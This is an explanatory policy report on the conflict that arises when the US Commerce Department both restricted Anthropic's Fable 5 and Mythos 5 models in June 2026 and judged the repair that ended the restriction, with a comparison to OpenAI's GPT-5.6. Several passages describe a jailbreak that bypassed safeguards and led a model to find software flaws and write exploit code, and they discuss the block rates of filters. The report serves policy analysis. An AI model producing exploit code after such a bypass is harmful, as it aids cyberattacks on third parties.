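# Conflicts when the same government body both restricts and certifies an AI model

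## Why restricting and certifying can conflict

A conflict of roles arises when one government body takes an AI model off the market and then decides whether it may return. The US Department of Commerce did both in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), on 12 June the department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rest of this account comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It then trained a new filter against the weakness that had alarmed the government, and the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the filter.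 On 30 June the department withdrew the controls.

This arrangement can cause trouble even when everyone acts in good faith. When a department judges whether a developer has repaired a model, it also indirectly judges its own order that made the repair necessary. Accepting a trivial change would make the order look hasty, while rejecting every change would make it look wise but harm the developer and its customers. A department that cares how its order looks may therefore find it hard to judge the repair on its merits.

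### Six steps

The work falls into six steps, and one body may hold some of them without holding the others.

1. Testing before release. Evaluators probe a model and its safeguards while the developer can still change them. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company describes weeks of such testing with the US government before Fable 5 went on sale.
2. Setting the standard. Somebody decides how much risk is too much, and how to measure it. By Anthropic's account, governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets round a model's safeguards.
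3. Ordering the restriction. In June the department used an "is-informed" letter, a tool of its export control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company at once, without a public rule.
4. Judging the remedy. Someone tests the developer's change and decides whether it cures the problem.
5. Lifting the restriction. An official with legal power ends the order.
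6. Monitoring afterwards. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw the letter that ended the June controls, in which Lutnick reserved the right to impose them again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Steps four and five are easy to confuse because a good test result usually comes just before the order ends. In June they were separate acts. CAISI tested the safeguards, while Lutnick tied the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled item ends up in the wrong hands, in a post that appears in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. How much weight the test carried in that evaluation is not public. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, did little to clarify this at a House hearing in July. When members pressed him on whether BIS had analysed the models itself, he answered that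 the assessment function sat elsewhere in Commerce, at CAISI (S&P Global, 2026).

### Certifying without a certificate

In ordinary product regulation, "certify" has a narrow meaning. StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* defines certification as an attestation by a third party that conveys assurance about a product, process or person. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the standards institute that houses CAISI, describes the process as examining the product against stated requirements, making a decision based on the evidence, attesting that the product meets the requirements, and sometimes conducting surveillance to keep the attestation valid. A test alone is not certification because it only supplies evidence for the attestation.

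No US statute provided for a certificate of this kind for AI models in June 2026, but officials made a finding that served much the same purpose. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It therefore makes sense to count any official finding that a product or remedy is good enough as certification, whatever the law calls it, since customers are unlikely to distinguish such a finding from a formal certificate.

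Because of this informality, nobody can tell exactly what the department approved. Carnahan and Phelps note that a standard covering only a coffee pot's cord cannot support confidence in the pot's electrical safety, since the heating element went unexamined. Similarly, Anthropic reported that in over 99% of cases its new filter blocks the technique that prompted the order. That result covers only one technique, but "Approve Fable 5" sounds like a finding about the whole model.

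Commerce neither makes nor buys Fable 5 in this transaction, so it counts as a third party in relation to Anthropic and its customers, but not in relation to its own order.

### Threats to independence

Accountants have the most developed vocabulary for this problem, because their work depends on people believing their opinions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes rules for government auditors known as the Yellow Book. The edition in force is *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), and its chapter *Independence* lists seven threats to auditors' independence. Auditors do not suspend products, so the examples below apply the list to a setting GAO did not write it for.

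| Threat | What goes wrong | Example from a model suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the reviewer | The testing centre relies on computing time that the suspended developer donates |
| Self-review | The reviewer fails to judge its own earlier work properly | The department that called a model dangerous decides whether the danger has passed |
| Bias | Political or other convictions colour the judgment | Officials who regard the developer as an opponent read a borderline result against it |
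| Familiarity | A close or long relationship makes the reviewer less objective | Evaluators who have worked beside the developer's engineers for two years take their word for the fix |
| Undue influence | Outsiders put pressure on the reviewer | The White House presses for a reopening while tests are still running |
| Management participation | The reviewer does the reviewed body's job | Officials help to design the filter that they will later test |
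| Structure | The reviewer's place in government limits its freedom | The testers report to the secretary who signed the order |

Some of these resemble documented events. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government while training the new filter, and on the day the controls ended it promised computing capacity for government testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to reopen access.

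The international ethics code for accountants, written by the standards board IESBA, lists fewer threats: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. It treats bias separately, as something that can affect any professional judgment. Advocacy means promoting a client's or employer's position until objectivity suffers, which is an obvious risk for an official who has just defended an order before Congress. The international code's definition of self-review fits a government department better than the Yellow Book's does. It covers any earlier judgment on which the reviewer will rely, including one by a colleague in the same organisation, while GAO focuses on auditors who earlier provided another service, such as designing the accounts system they now audit.

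The test under both codes is whether a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude that the reviewer is independent. Neither requires proof that a result was skewed, so a threat to independence can be unacceptable even if the reviewer reached the right answer. For the same reason, such threats, however many, are not evidence that CAISI or BIS got anything wrong in June.

### Degrees of combination

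The seriousness of the threats depends on how closely the government has joined the two roles. In the closest arrangement, the same officials order the restriction and judge the remedy. In a looser one, a single agency can assign the two jobs to different staff. In an even looser one, separate offices do the two jobs but report to the same political head.

In June, Commerce separated some of these steps but not others. Lutnick signed both the order and the letter that ended it, so one official was responsible for steps three and five. CAISI was responsible for the testing in step four. It sits in a different part of the department from BIS but under the same secretary.

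Whether the looser forms are safer depends on the threat. An official's wish to have been right presumably has less influence when people with no part in the order examine the remedy. Pressure from above does not weaken in the same way, because it reaches every office the secretary controls. When GAO assesses independence, it counts all the offices of an audit organisation under common control as one organisation, so it gives little credit for internal separation. It looks instead for arrangements such as placing the auditor in another branch of government, or giving the auditor a head whom only a legislature can remove. CAISI has no such arrangement. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the centre's newly chosen leader, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

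### Capture is a different fault

If a regulator ends an order quickly and the company concerned benefits, critics will say that industry has captured the regulator. The idea goes back to George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have identified him with it ever since.

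In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly or consistently turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They say anyone who alleges capture should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that the industry deliberately did enough to have plausibly caused part of that shift. They think it is far too easy to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it, as Stigler did, because a company may gain from a rule by coincidence, by official error, or because the rule was a good one. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases.

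By this test, the end of the June order is not evidence of capture. Anthropic benefited, but one favourable decision does not establish a pattern, and granting a company's request to end an order against it may also be in the public interest.

Self-review can distort a decision without any industry influence. For example, a department might keep a harmless model offline for six months because its officials won't admit a mistake, which hurts both the developer and the public. Capture can occur even when different agencies hold the two roles, as when a rival firm regularly lobbies both and persuades one to restrict models and the other to reject the fixes. The two faults can occur together, but a remedy for one may not address the other.

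### Two directions

The conflict can make a department too slow to lift a restriction. If it lifts the order soon after a small repair, people may ask why the order was necessary, and the department can delay that question by asking for another test or a wider fix. Economists have formally modeled this kind of incentive, and it is probably what most people picture when they hear that a regulator is reviewing itself.

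Holding both powers can also make a department certify a model too quickly. Suspending a popular product hurts the government that ordered the suspension. Three days into the June ban, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that both sides wanted a fast settlement, the government because delay could shake confidence in the American AI industry as a whole. A department in that position needs a remedy it can cite to justify lifting the ban, and may not examine the proposed one closely.

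The eighteen days between order and release are compatible with haste, delay or a sound decision, so we cannot tell from speed alone which pull was at work. Anthropic's report that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong is more telling. If the company has described CAISI's view fairly, the testers did not alter their findings to protect their department's order, since praise for the old safeguards weakens the case for it. But then it is unclear what the new filter was for, apart from giving both sides a way to end the dispute. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government's supporters would answer that the danger was real, as David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling "the operability of a cyber weapon". Outsiders cannot settle the point without CAISI's own findings.

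### The case for one body

One advantage of keeping the roles together is that it avoids splitting scarce experts between two teams. Transformer describes CAISI as small, with about $15 million in funding this year, but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its British counterpart has almost six times the funding. A second American team that could check a remedy independently would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts, which might leave the country with two weak evaluators.

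One department can also move fast. Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process for licence applications, which includes the State, Defense and Energy departments. A department that can impose a restriction without the others can presumably lift it without them too, and even a few days' delay matters when hundreds of millions of users are without a product. The people who know exactly why they issued an order should also be the first to know what would satisfy it.

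However, the argument from expertise holds only if the department listens to its experts. According to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though CAISI and BIS report to the same secretary.

The remaining argument is about accountability, which Britain recently debated in public. After the 2017 fire in London's Grenfell Tower killed 72 people, the official inquiry blamed fragmented responsibility for building safety, among other failings. Civil Service World's *Grenfell Inquiry* says the inquiry recommended a single construction regulator reporting to one secretary of state, who would answer to parliament for all aspects of fire safety. The regulator would also have certified construction products. The government agreed to create the regulator but refused to give it the certifying role. The UK government's *Progress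 report September 2026* (2026) restates the refusal, saying the role would create "a new conflict of interest within the regulator". Inside Housing's *Government to introduce new single construction regulator* explains that the body testing products would also oversee whether the testing was adequate.

The refusal left certification with private companies, a system the inquiry had heavily criticised. The government has since proposed requiring those companies to hold a licence from the national regulator, follow a statutory code and act independently of commercial interests.

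## The government record on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Britain debated the two roles before it created its regulator. In the United States, the Commerce Department took on both within three weeks, while the government was still deciding how to examine new models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which, according to S&P Global (2026), developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said officials had warned Anthropic that its next release would be the first test case. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order.

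### Testing before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch post of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 sends requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure firms. Anthropic released the model to the general public only because it expected the filters to hold.

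According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those filters beforehand. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. The launch post adds that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic names no American agency in that passage, so CAISI's share of the work is unclear. Transformer notes that the system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, lists several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

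Whether the government agreed to the launch is in dispute. According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company gave notice of the release date several times and the government did not object. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that it had received explicit approval to deploy Fable. The second claim is much stronger than the first, and neither side has published a document that would settle the matter. If some official did approve the launch, the government had already certified Fable 5 in the loose sense, and the order three days after release reversed that finding. Officials who then examined the repair would have had two opposing earlier judgments to defend.

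### The order of 12 June

The alarm came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud computing supplier, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Amazon researchers had found a way to phrase requests that bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

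Amazon's ties to Anthropic make its motives unclear. A ban would hurt Amazon's investment in Anthropic and its cloud business, which resells access to Claude, so the warning does not look like an attempt to harm a rival. But Amazon has said publicly only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

Officials and critics also disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. Administration officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including small and old ones, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. An administration official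 answered that other models were no threat to national security because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. The critics were describing what the technique had extracted, while the official was describing what the model could do without filters. The official's point is persuasive only if the small breach was a sign that a larger one was possible.

On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm, according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both products down. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access. Lutnick signed the letter, but a US official told Axios that he did so at Trump's direction (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night and told him the order meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied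 that this was the goal. The department's order formally restricted foreign access, but it was in effect a recall, as the department intended.

Officials gave different reasons for the controls. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Another official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls. A source who knew the administration's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". A source close to the company denied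 that it had ever refused to fix anything.

Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already hostile before the order. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and a couple of weeks before the order the administration had threatened export controls over a foreign entity's access to Mythos. The White House said the entity had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor," one official told Axios. Such hostility could distort a review of the repair even if the reviewers had no stake in the original order.

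The reason for a restriction also determines what would remedy it. If the reason is a jailbreak, the developer can train a better filter and a laboratory can test it. If officials are worried about foreign intelligence services, the developer needs controls on who gets access. If officials have lost trust in the company, testing its product won't restore that trust. Axios quoted a source who said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks might be impossible, so the answer might simply be an "attitude fix".

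### From the order to the release

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with them on Monday 15 June. Many other offices joined over the next two weeks, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Treasury's chief information officer. The US official who spoke to Axios said Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already resolved the problem and had only fine-tuning left to do. CAISI and the NSA told the company its changes weren't good enough. Anthropic made more changes, and the agency heads gradually approved them.

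This is the only report in either case of a government tester rejecting a fix, and it counts against the suspicion that the department would have taken any excuse to reopen. But it comes from one unnamed official in a government that had strong reasons to want the process to look rigorous. Nobody has said what the first changes failed to do.

The first release came on 26 June, when Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under the full controls. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder: "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government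 standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to alter the list at any time.

The department first lifted restrictions on the version with fewer safeguards. That makes sense if officials were worried about who would use the model, since they could vet a hundred organisations but not the public. It also means that the first decision probably did not depend on the new filter, which Anthropic had built for Fable 5. The "safeguards" Lutnick had in mind may have been little more than the list of organisations.

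Before that letter, officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed the government's security concerns, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Fortune (2026). The promise is reasonable, but it lets the government decide when its own concerns have been addressed.

The second letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

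- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report any malicious activity to the government.

These promises all concern conduct. As reported, they include no pass mark for the filter, no test it must keep passing and no review date, although Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises. The promise about future models has little to do with a flaw in Fable 5. Trump's executive order had left cooperation before a release voluntary, but Commerce obtained a commitment to cooperate from a company that needed the controls lifted. A body with both powers can therefore go wrong, even without pride or haste, by withholding approval of a repair until the developer concedes something else. The letters do not prove that this happened. Anthropic may have been glad to agree, having worked with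 government testers for nearly two years. But Bove points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration or the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale.

Lutnick's later explanation was more about the company than its filter. When Axios asked him in September whether he trusted Amodei, he said, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

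### Kessler's testimony and CAISI's part

In July the House Committee on Foreign Affairs questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about the order. He said that it had gone through no interagency review and that the rules required none. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying a Politico account, reports that Bessent, Cairncross, several White House aides and Kessler himself took part in discussions before the letter went out. Other agencies were therefore involved, but Commerce skipped their formal sign-off. A formal sign-off leaves a record that others can later check against the reasons officials give, whereas a day of phone calls among senior people may leave none.

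Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about Jassy's call. He would neither confirm nor deny it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whose evaluation that was, he pointed to CAISI.

Transformer reports that CAISI played only a peripheral part in the decision, although anyone listening would have concluded that CAISI had judged the models dangerous and BIS had acted on its finding. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a "war of influence" among people with the president's ear, including David Sacks, Susie Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Fall had reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, and his office seems to have tested the model in the days before the ban, but the results had little effect on the decision.

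The two accounts are compatible if we take Kessler literally. He told the committee where the assessment function sits in the department, but he did not say that CAISI had recommended the order. The timing also favours Transformer's version. About a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter, which left little time to test Amazon's technique properly, so Kessler probably meant a broader evaluation of what the model could do. However, the US official who spoke to Axios said that the government ran its own tests once it became apparent that the issue needed attention, without saying whether that was before or after the letter.

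How serious the conflict of roles was in June depends on which account is right. If CAISI supplied the judgment behind the order, it reviewed its own work when it tested the new filter. If senior officials had already decided and CAISI's results hardly mattered, the centre had no finding of its own to protect, and the self-review threat applies to Lutnick and BIS instead. The BIS evaluation that Lutnick cited when he withdrew the controls was either the bureau's own judgment about diversion, which it does not count as assessment, or CAISI's evaluation under the bureau's name.

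Members of both parties were critical. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of through public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

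### CAISI's reported verdict

The only public source for CAISI's finding that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" is one sentence in Anthropic's 30 June post. If that sentence is accurate, it is evidence against the simplest version of the self-review worry, because a tester trying to vindicate the department would have found the old safeguards weak and only the new ones strong.

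The verdict does not rule out every bias at CAISI. The centre had no legal power to make Anthropic hand over a model, so it needed the company's goodwill, which gave it a reason to be generous about both old and new safeguards. The praise is consistent with an honest finding, but also with one made more lenient by familiarity with the developer.

The US official also claims that CAISI and the NSA rejected the first changes. This claim and the praise could both be true, since safeguards can withstand nearly every attack and still let one technique through, and an early patch might have failed to stop that one. But in that case the general praise would not cover the particular weakness that the department had ordered Anthropic to fix. It is equally possible that each side has passed on only the part of CAISI's opinion that suited it.

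Even taken at face value, the verdict is weak evidence because it reached the public only through the developer. Anthropic needed to show that its product was safe at launch and that it had since repaired it, and this sentence supported both claims. The company attributed the view to researchers from the centre but quoted no written finding. Readers do not learn how many attacks the researchers tried, how long they had, what they compared the safeguards with, or whether they had reservations. The lack of a correction from Commerce also means little, because officials had told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its reviews.

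Press reports have repeated CAISI's verdict without adding support for it, and some have left out part of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, for example, reported only CAISI's praise for the new safeguards. Without the praise for the old ones, the verdict reads like an ordinary certification of a successful repair, and the awkward question about the order doesn't come up.

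The figure of over 99% is Anthropic's own measurement of how often the new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report. The company does not attribute it to CAISI, although the two statements are close enough together that a reader could confuse them. Repeated attempts could still get past such a filter. If it missed exactly 1% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. That may well be right, but an outside tester's report would be needed to confirm it.

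A written standard would have made CAISI's opinion easier to interpret, but none existed. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a technique on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's account of the June bypass is right, the technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. The drafters include the company whose model the government suspended and the company that reported it, so they have a stake in the result. But a published threshold, whoever wrote it, would make it harder for a department to tighten or loosen its standard after the fact.

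AISI could in principle have supplied a second opinion, since it belongs to another government and had no part in the American order. Its early progress towards a universal jailbreak is a less favourable finding than "extraordinarily strong", though the two do not contradict each other. But Anthropic decides whether AISI can test its models before release. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the company declined in September to let the institute do so for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

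### GPT-5.6

In the last week of June, before the restrictions on Anthropic had ended, the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House, asked OpenAI to release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complied but told employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model." He had also discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

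Nobody had reported a flaw in GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted assurance that the safeguards were adequate. The later review was easier to conduct honestly because officials had asked for time without alleging a problem with the model, so a good test result would not embarrass anyone.

CAISI ran further tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. In July a source told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI announced it for that Thursday. A White House official then disputed the source's account, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to the executive order of 2 June, in which Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing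 or preclearance for AI models.

Other officials had given a different impression. In June, one told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the executive order. A company that had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening had good reason to treat a request as mandatory.

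The denial makes it harder to hold the reviewers to account. In Anthropic's case, an official signed a letter and can be asked about it. If nobody gave OpenAI permission, no official is responsible for finding GPT-5.6 safe enough, and a company that failed to get approval would have no decision to challenge. Officials still get most of the influence that issuing a certificate would give them.

The two cases compare as follows at each of the six steps.

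| Step | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Anthropic, AISI, private testers and US government testers | CAISI, with OpenAI's experts on hand |
| Setting the standard | Nobody in advance | Nobody in advance |
| Ordering the restriction | Lutnick, by letter, reportedly at Trump's direction | Two White House offices, by request |
| Judging the remedy | CAISI and the NSA tested; agency heads approved | No reported flaw to remedy; CAISI tested the model |
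| Lifting the restriction | Lutnick, by letters of 26 and 30 June | A reported green light that the White House denies giving |
| Monitoring afterwards | Anthropic reports malicious activity; Commerce can reimpose the controls | No reported arrangement |

The roles were formally more separate in OpenAI's case. The White House asked the company to hold the model back, and the Commerce Department tested it under a secretary who had not signed any order against it.

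### The tester's position since June

CAISI did this work without stable leadership. The White House removed its new director in April. Fall took over, then resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, became acting director. Representative Ro Khanna described these changes in a letter of 13 August asking Lutnick to explain them (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). In November, CAISI still had no successor to Raman, and the head of the institute was doing both jobs, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

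The instruction to stop publishing became known on 9 June, the day Fable 5 went on sale. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials including Cairncross had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the executive order. The officials were reportedly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason to withhold details of how a safeguard fails, but a poor one to withhold whether a model passed or how long the testers had with it.

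The halt was not total either. In July the standards institute's website carried a preliminary assessment by AISI and CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. So CAISI could publish an unflattering result about a Chinese model in the same summer that its results on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 stayed private. Khanna complained that there was a gap in what it published on Chinese models too, since it had reportedly stopped releasing its findings about propaganda and censorship in them. Politics influences which of CAISI's results are published, so it would be unwise to treat them as a fair sample of its work.

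Nobody outside government can tell whether Commerce's double role altered the outcome without seeing CAISI's results, the evaluation that Lutnick attributed to BIS, and the reasons for rejecting Anthropic's first changes. A separate reviewer might have released both products when Commerce did. Even with full records, two cases would be too few to establish a pattern, and both ended in release, so there is no final refusal to compare them with.

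The executive order called for a formal process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models, with an August deadline, which might have provided a standard for judging such decisions. Both reviews ended before then, and at the start of July sources told Axios that a lot of work remained on a framework with timelines and transparency standards. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by November, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News, his administration had not said how it would monitor them. Even if a framework that officials kept to themselves helped them be consistent, developers and Congress could not use it to notice when they were not.

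Meanwhile the centre was moving closer to the White House. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited another report by The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. By then the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The following month two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence the centre's findings, or that someone would soften them to please the industry. Others thought that being nearer the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view deserves some weight, because Transformer's main complaint about the events of June was that nobody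 had to listen to CAISI.

But the three officials were to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both men run offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If the plan went ahead, the people who request restrictions would also supervise people who test whether a model is fit for release, which would end the separation between the two roles in OpenAI's case. The roles may always have been less separate than they looked. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. That would be around April, before either company had launched its model.

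## What US law says about combining the two roles

American law rarely forbids a single body from both accusing a company and judging it. Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission write rules, enforce them and decide who has broken them. A developer that objects to the Commerce Department's double role in June therefore has to show more than the double role itself. How much more depends first on the Constitution and then on two statutes, one of which makes most of the other inapplicable.

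### A medical board that investigated and judged

The Constitution's guarantee of due process entitles people to a fair tribunal before a court or government agency takes away their liberty or property. The leading case on combined roles is the US Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Duane Larkin, a doctor licensed in Wisconsin, performed abortions in Milwaukee. In July 1973 the state's Examining Board, made up of practising physicians, held a closed hearing to investigate him. His lawyer could attend but not cross-examine witnesses. Two months later the board announced a second hearing to decide whether to suspend Larkin's licence for practising under another name, letting an unlicensed doctor perform abortions and splitting fees.

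A federal court stopped the second hearing because it thought the board could not fairly judge charges from its own investigation. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Larkin had to overcome a presumption that officials are honest, and show that "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness" made the risk of bias intolerable. The justices noted that a judge who finds probable cause for an arrest may go on to preside over the trial. If the board later cleared Larkin, it would not be admitting a mistake, since it would have heard more evidence by then.

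The presumption does not hold when the decision-maker has money at stake or has suffered personal abuse from the party being judged. A court may also find, on the special facts of a case, that the risk of unfairness is too high, for example because officials have already made up their minds. The opinion lists lower-court cases that came out both ways. In one, the Civil Aeronautics Board published a report blaming a crash on pilot error and then heard the pilot's appeal against a suspension, and the court allowed it. In another, the court found a violation when an FTC commissioner gave a speech showing that he had partly decided a pending case. Officials' remarks about Anthropic's "recklessness" resemble the speech more than the report, but they came from unnamed people, and a court would want to know what Lutnick himself thought.

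The reasoning in *Withrow* does not fully apply to a suspended AI model. The justices accepted that the board had formed an initial opinion because Larkin could contest it at a full adversary hearing before losing his licence. Anthropic lost its market within hours and had no hearing before or after. The justices also noted in a footnote that reviewing one's own past decisions "raises problems that are not present here". They cited earlier rulings that when the law requires a review of an initial decision, someone other than the original decision-maker must conduct it. The Wisconsin board had only found probable cause, whereas Lutnick had already imposed the restriction that he later had to reconsider.

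Whether a decision to lift the order falls under that footnote depends on what the developer argues. The official faces a new question if the developer accepts the order and presents a repair, but is being asked to review the original decision if the developer says the model was never dangerous. Anthropic did both, disputing the seriousness of the jailbreak while training a filter against it.

The Wisconsin board changed its procedure in response to the lower court, before the Supreme Court ruled in its favour. It assigned each new case to one member to investigate and kept the other members out of the investigation. A state board of working doctors could evidently manage some separation that the Constitution did not require.

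### A prosecutor who became the judge

The US Supreme Court set a limit on combining roles in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016). In the 1980s Ronald Castille, then Philadelphia's district attorney, approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams for murder. Almost three decades later, a lower court found that the trial prosecutor had suppressed evidence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. By then Castille was chief justice of the state's supreme court. He refused to step aside and joined the decision that reinstated the death sentence.

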